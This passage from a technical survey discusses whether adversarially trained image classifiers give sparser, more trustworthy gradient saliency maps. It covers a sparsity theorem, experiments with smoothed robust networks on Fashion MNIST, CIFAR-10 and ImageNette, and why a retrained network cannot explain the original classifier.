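where α is the limit of λ/ε, and complexity is the lowest weight-decay cost at which an infinitely wide network can represent the function. According to Lunk and colleagues, this favours gradients that are zero at many samples and sparse at the rest, which lie near the decision boundary.

The final choice matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest loss. The theorem allows cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but this loss is strictly convex, so it has a single best function and the gradient penalty doesn't affect the limit. Ties can occur with an absolute-error loss, in areas where both classes are equally likely. The theorem is therefore a limited explanation of sparsity in image networks, which people usually train with cross-entropy and a fixed ε. It also doesn't cover deep networks, and its training objective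 matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses.

Lunk and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet provide broader support. Networks trained against larger changes to the input had smaller sums of absolute derivatives and more derivatives close to zero. Shorter gradients alone would produce both results, but sparsity also increased on a measure that doesn't depend on the gradient's length. As expected from the argument about absolute values, neither weight decay nor training against changes of limited Euclidean length increased that measure. Training against small changes made the gradients sparser with little loss of accuracy.

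A sparse map can be uninformative. If the gradient is zero at samples far from the boundary, the map there is as sparse as possible but identifies no features.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues tested whether smoothing inside the network improves the saliency maps of robust models. They trained networks with a smoothing step after the first block of layers. This step blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, combines the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. They compared standard, robust and smoothed robust networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

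The table gives results for plain gradients. Robust accuracy is accuracy under small worst-case changes to the input. The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have scores of equal size and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of the total. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the explanation with the change in the logits, and lower is better.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gini index | ROS |
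|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion MNIST | robust | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST | robust, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | robust, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
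| ImageNette | robust | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | robust, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two data sets and slightly sparser on the third, but worsened ROS on all three. Smoothing then improved ROS somewhat, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and the smoothed networks still had worse ROS than the standard ones. Other filters sometimes gave better ROS than the standard network. A median filter lowered it to 10.01 on Fashion MNIST, and a mean filter lowered it to 2.52 on ImageNette.

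When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images instead, the maps of robust networks changed less than those of standard networks, and smoothing improved them further. This can be consistent with the ROS results because ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. A robust network's logits also change less when the input changes, so its ROS can rise even if its map is steadier. For someone worried about scanner noise, the direct comparison of maps is more relevant.

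Accuracy was about 10 points lower with robust training on the first two data sets and 25 to 30 points lower on ImageNette. The ImageNette networks were trained against changes of only 1/255 of the pixel range, so the loss there may be due more to the training set-up than to robustness itself.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how sufficient the explanation was at 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for robust ones and 3.33 for smoothed ones. They rated their trust in the classification at 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When they saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible.

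The students preferred the cleaner maps, but the study didn't test whether those maps helped them predict what the network would do. The trust ratings also give reason for caution, because the robust and smoothed networks made about twice as many errors as the standard ones on ordinary images from these data sets.

### A retrained network is a different classifier

A bank or hospital that uses a standard network can't explain that network's decisions by training a robust one and showing the robust one's maps. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of Bhusal and colleagues' standard and robust networks differ by 10.4 percentage points, so the two networks must disagree on at least 10.4% of the test images. On those images, the robust network's map would explain a different label from the one the standard network gave.

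An adversarially trained classifier may agree with the classifier in use on most samples but have a different gradient. Suppose the classifier in use computes 0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2 and the adversarially trained one computes 0.5·x1. The second has the sparser gradient, (0.5, 0), but anyone who used it to explain the first would wrongly conclude that x2 has no effect. That gradient is a valid explanation only if the organisation also uses the new classifier to make its decisions and accepts the change in accuracy.

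Smoothing the network only to compute the explanation causes a milder form of the same problem. With β = 1, the softplus version of the network that returns the larger of two features outputs 3.74 at (3, 2.99), where the original outputs 3. But the smoothed copy keeps the original's weights, and the user can vary β to check how much the explanation depends on the smoothing, whereas retraining gives no such control over which features the new classifier uses.
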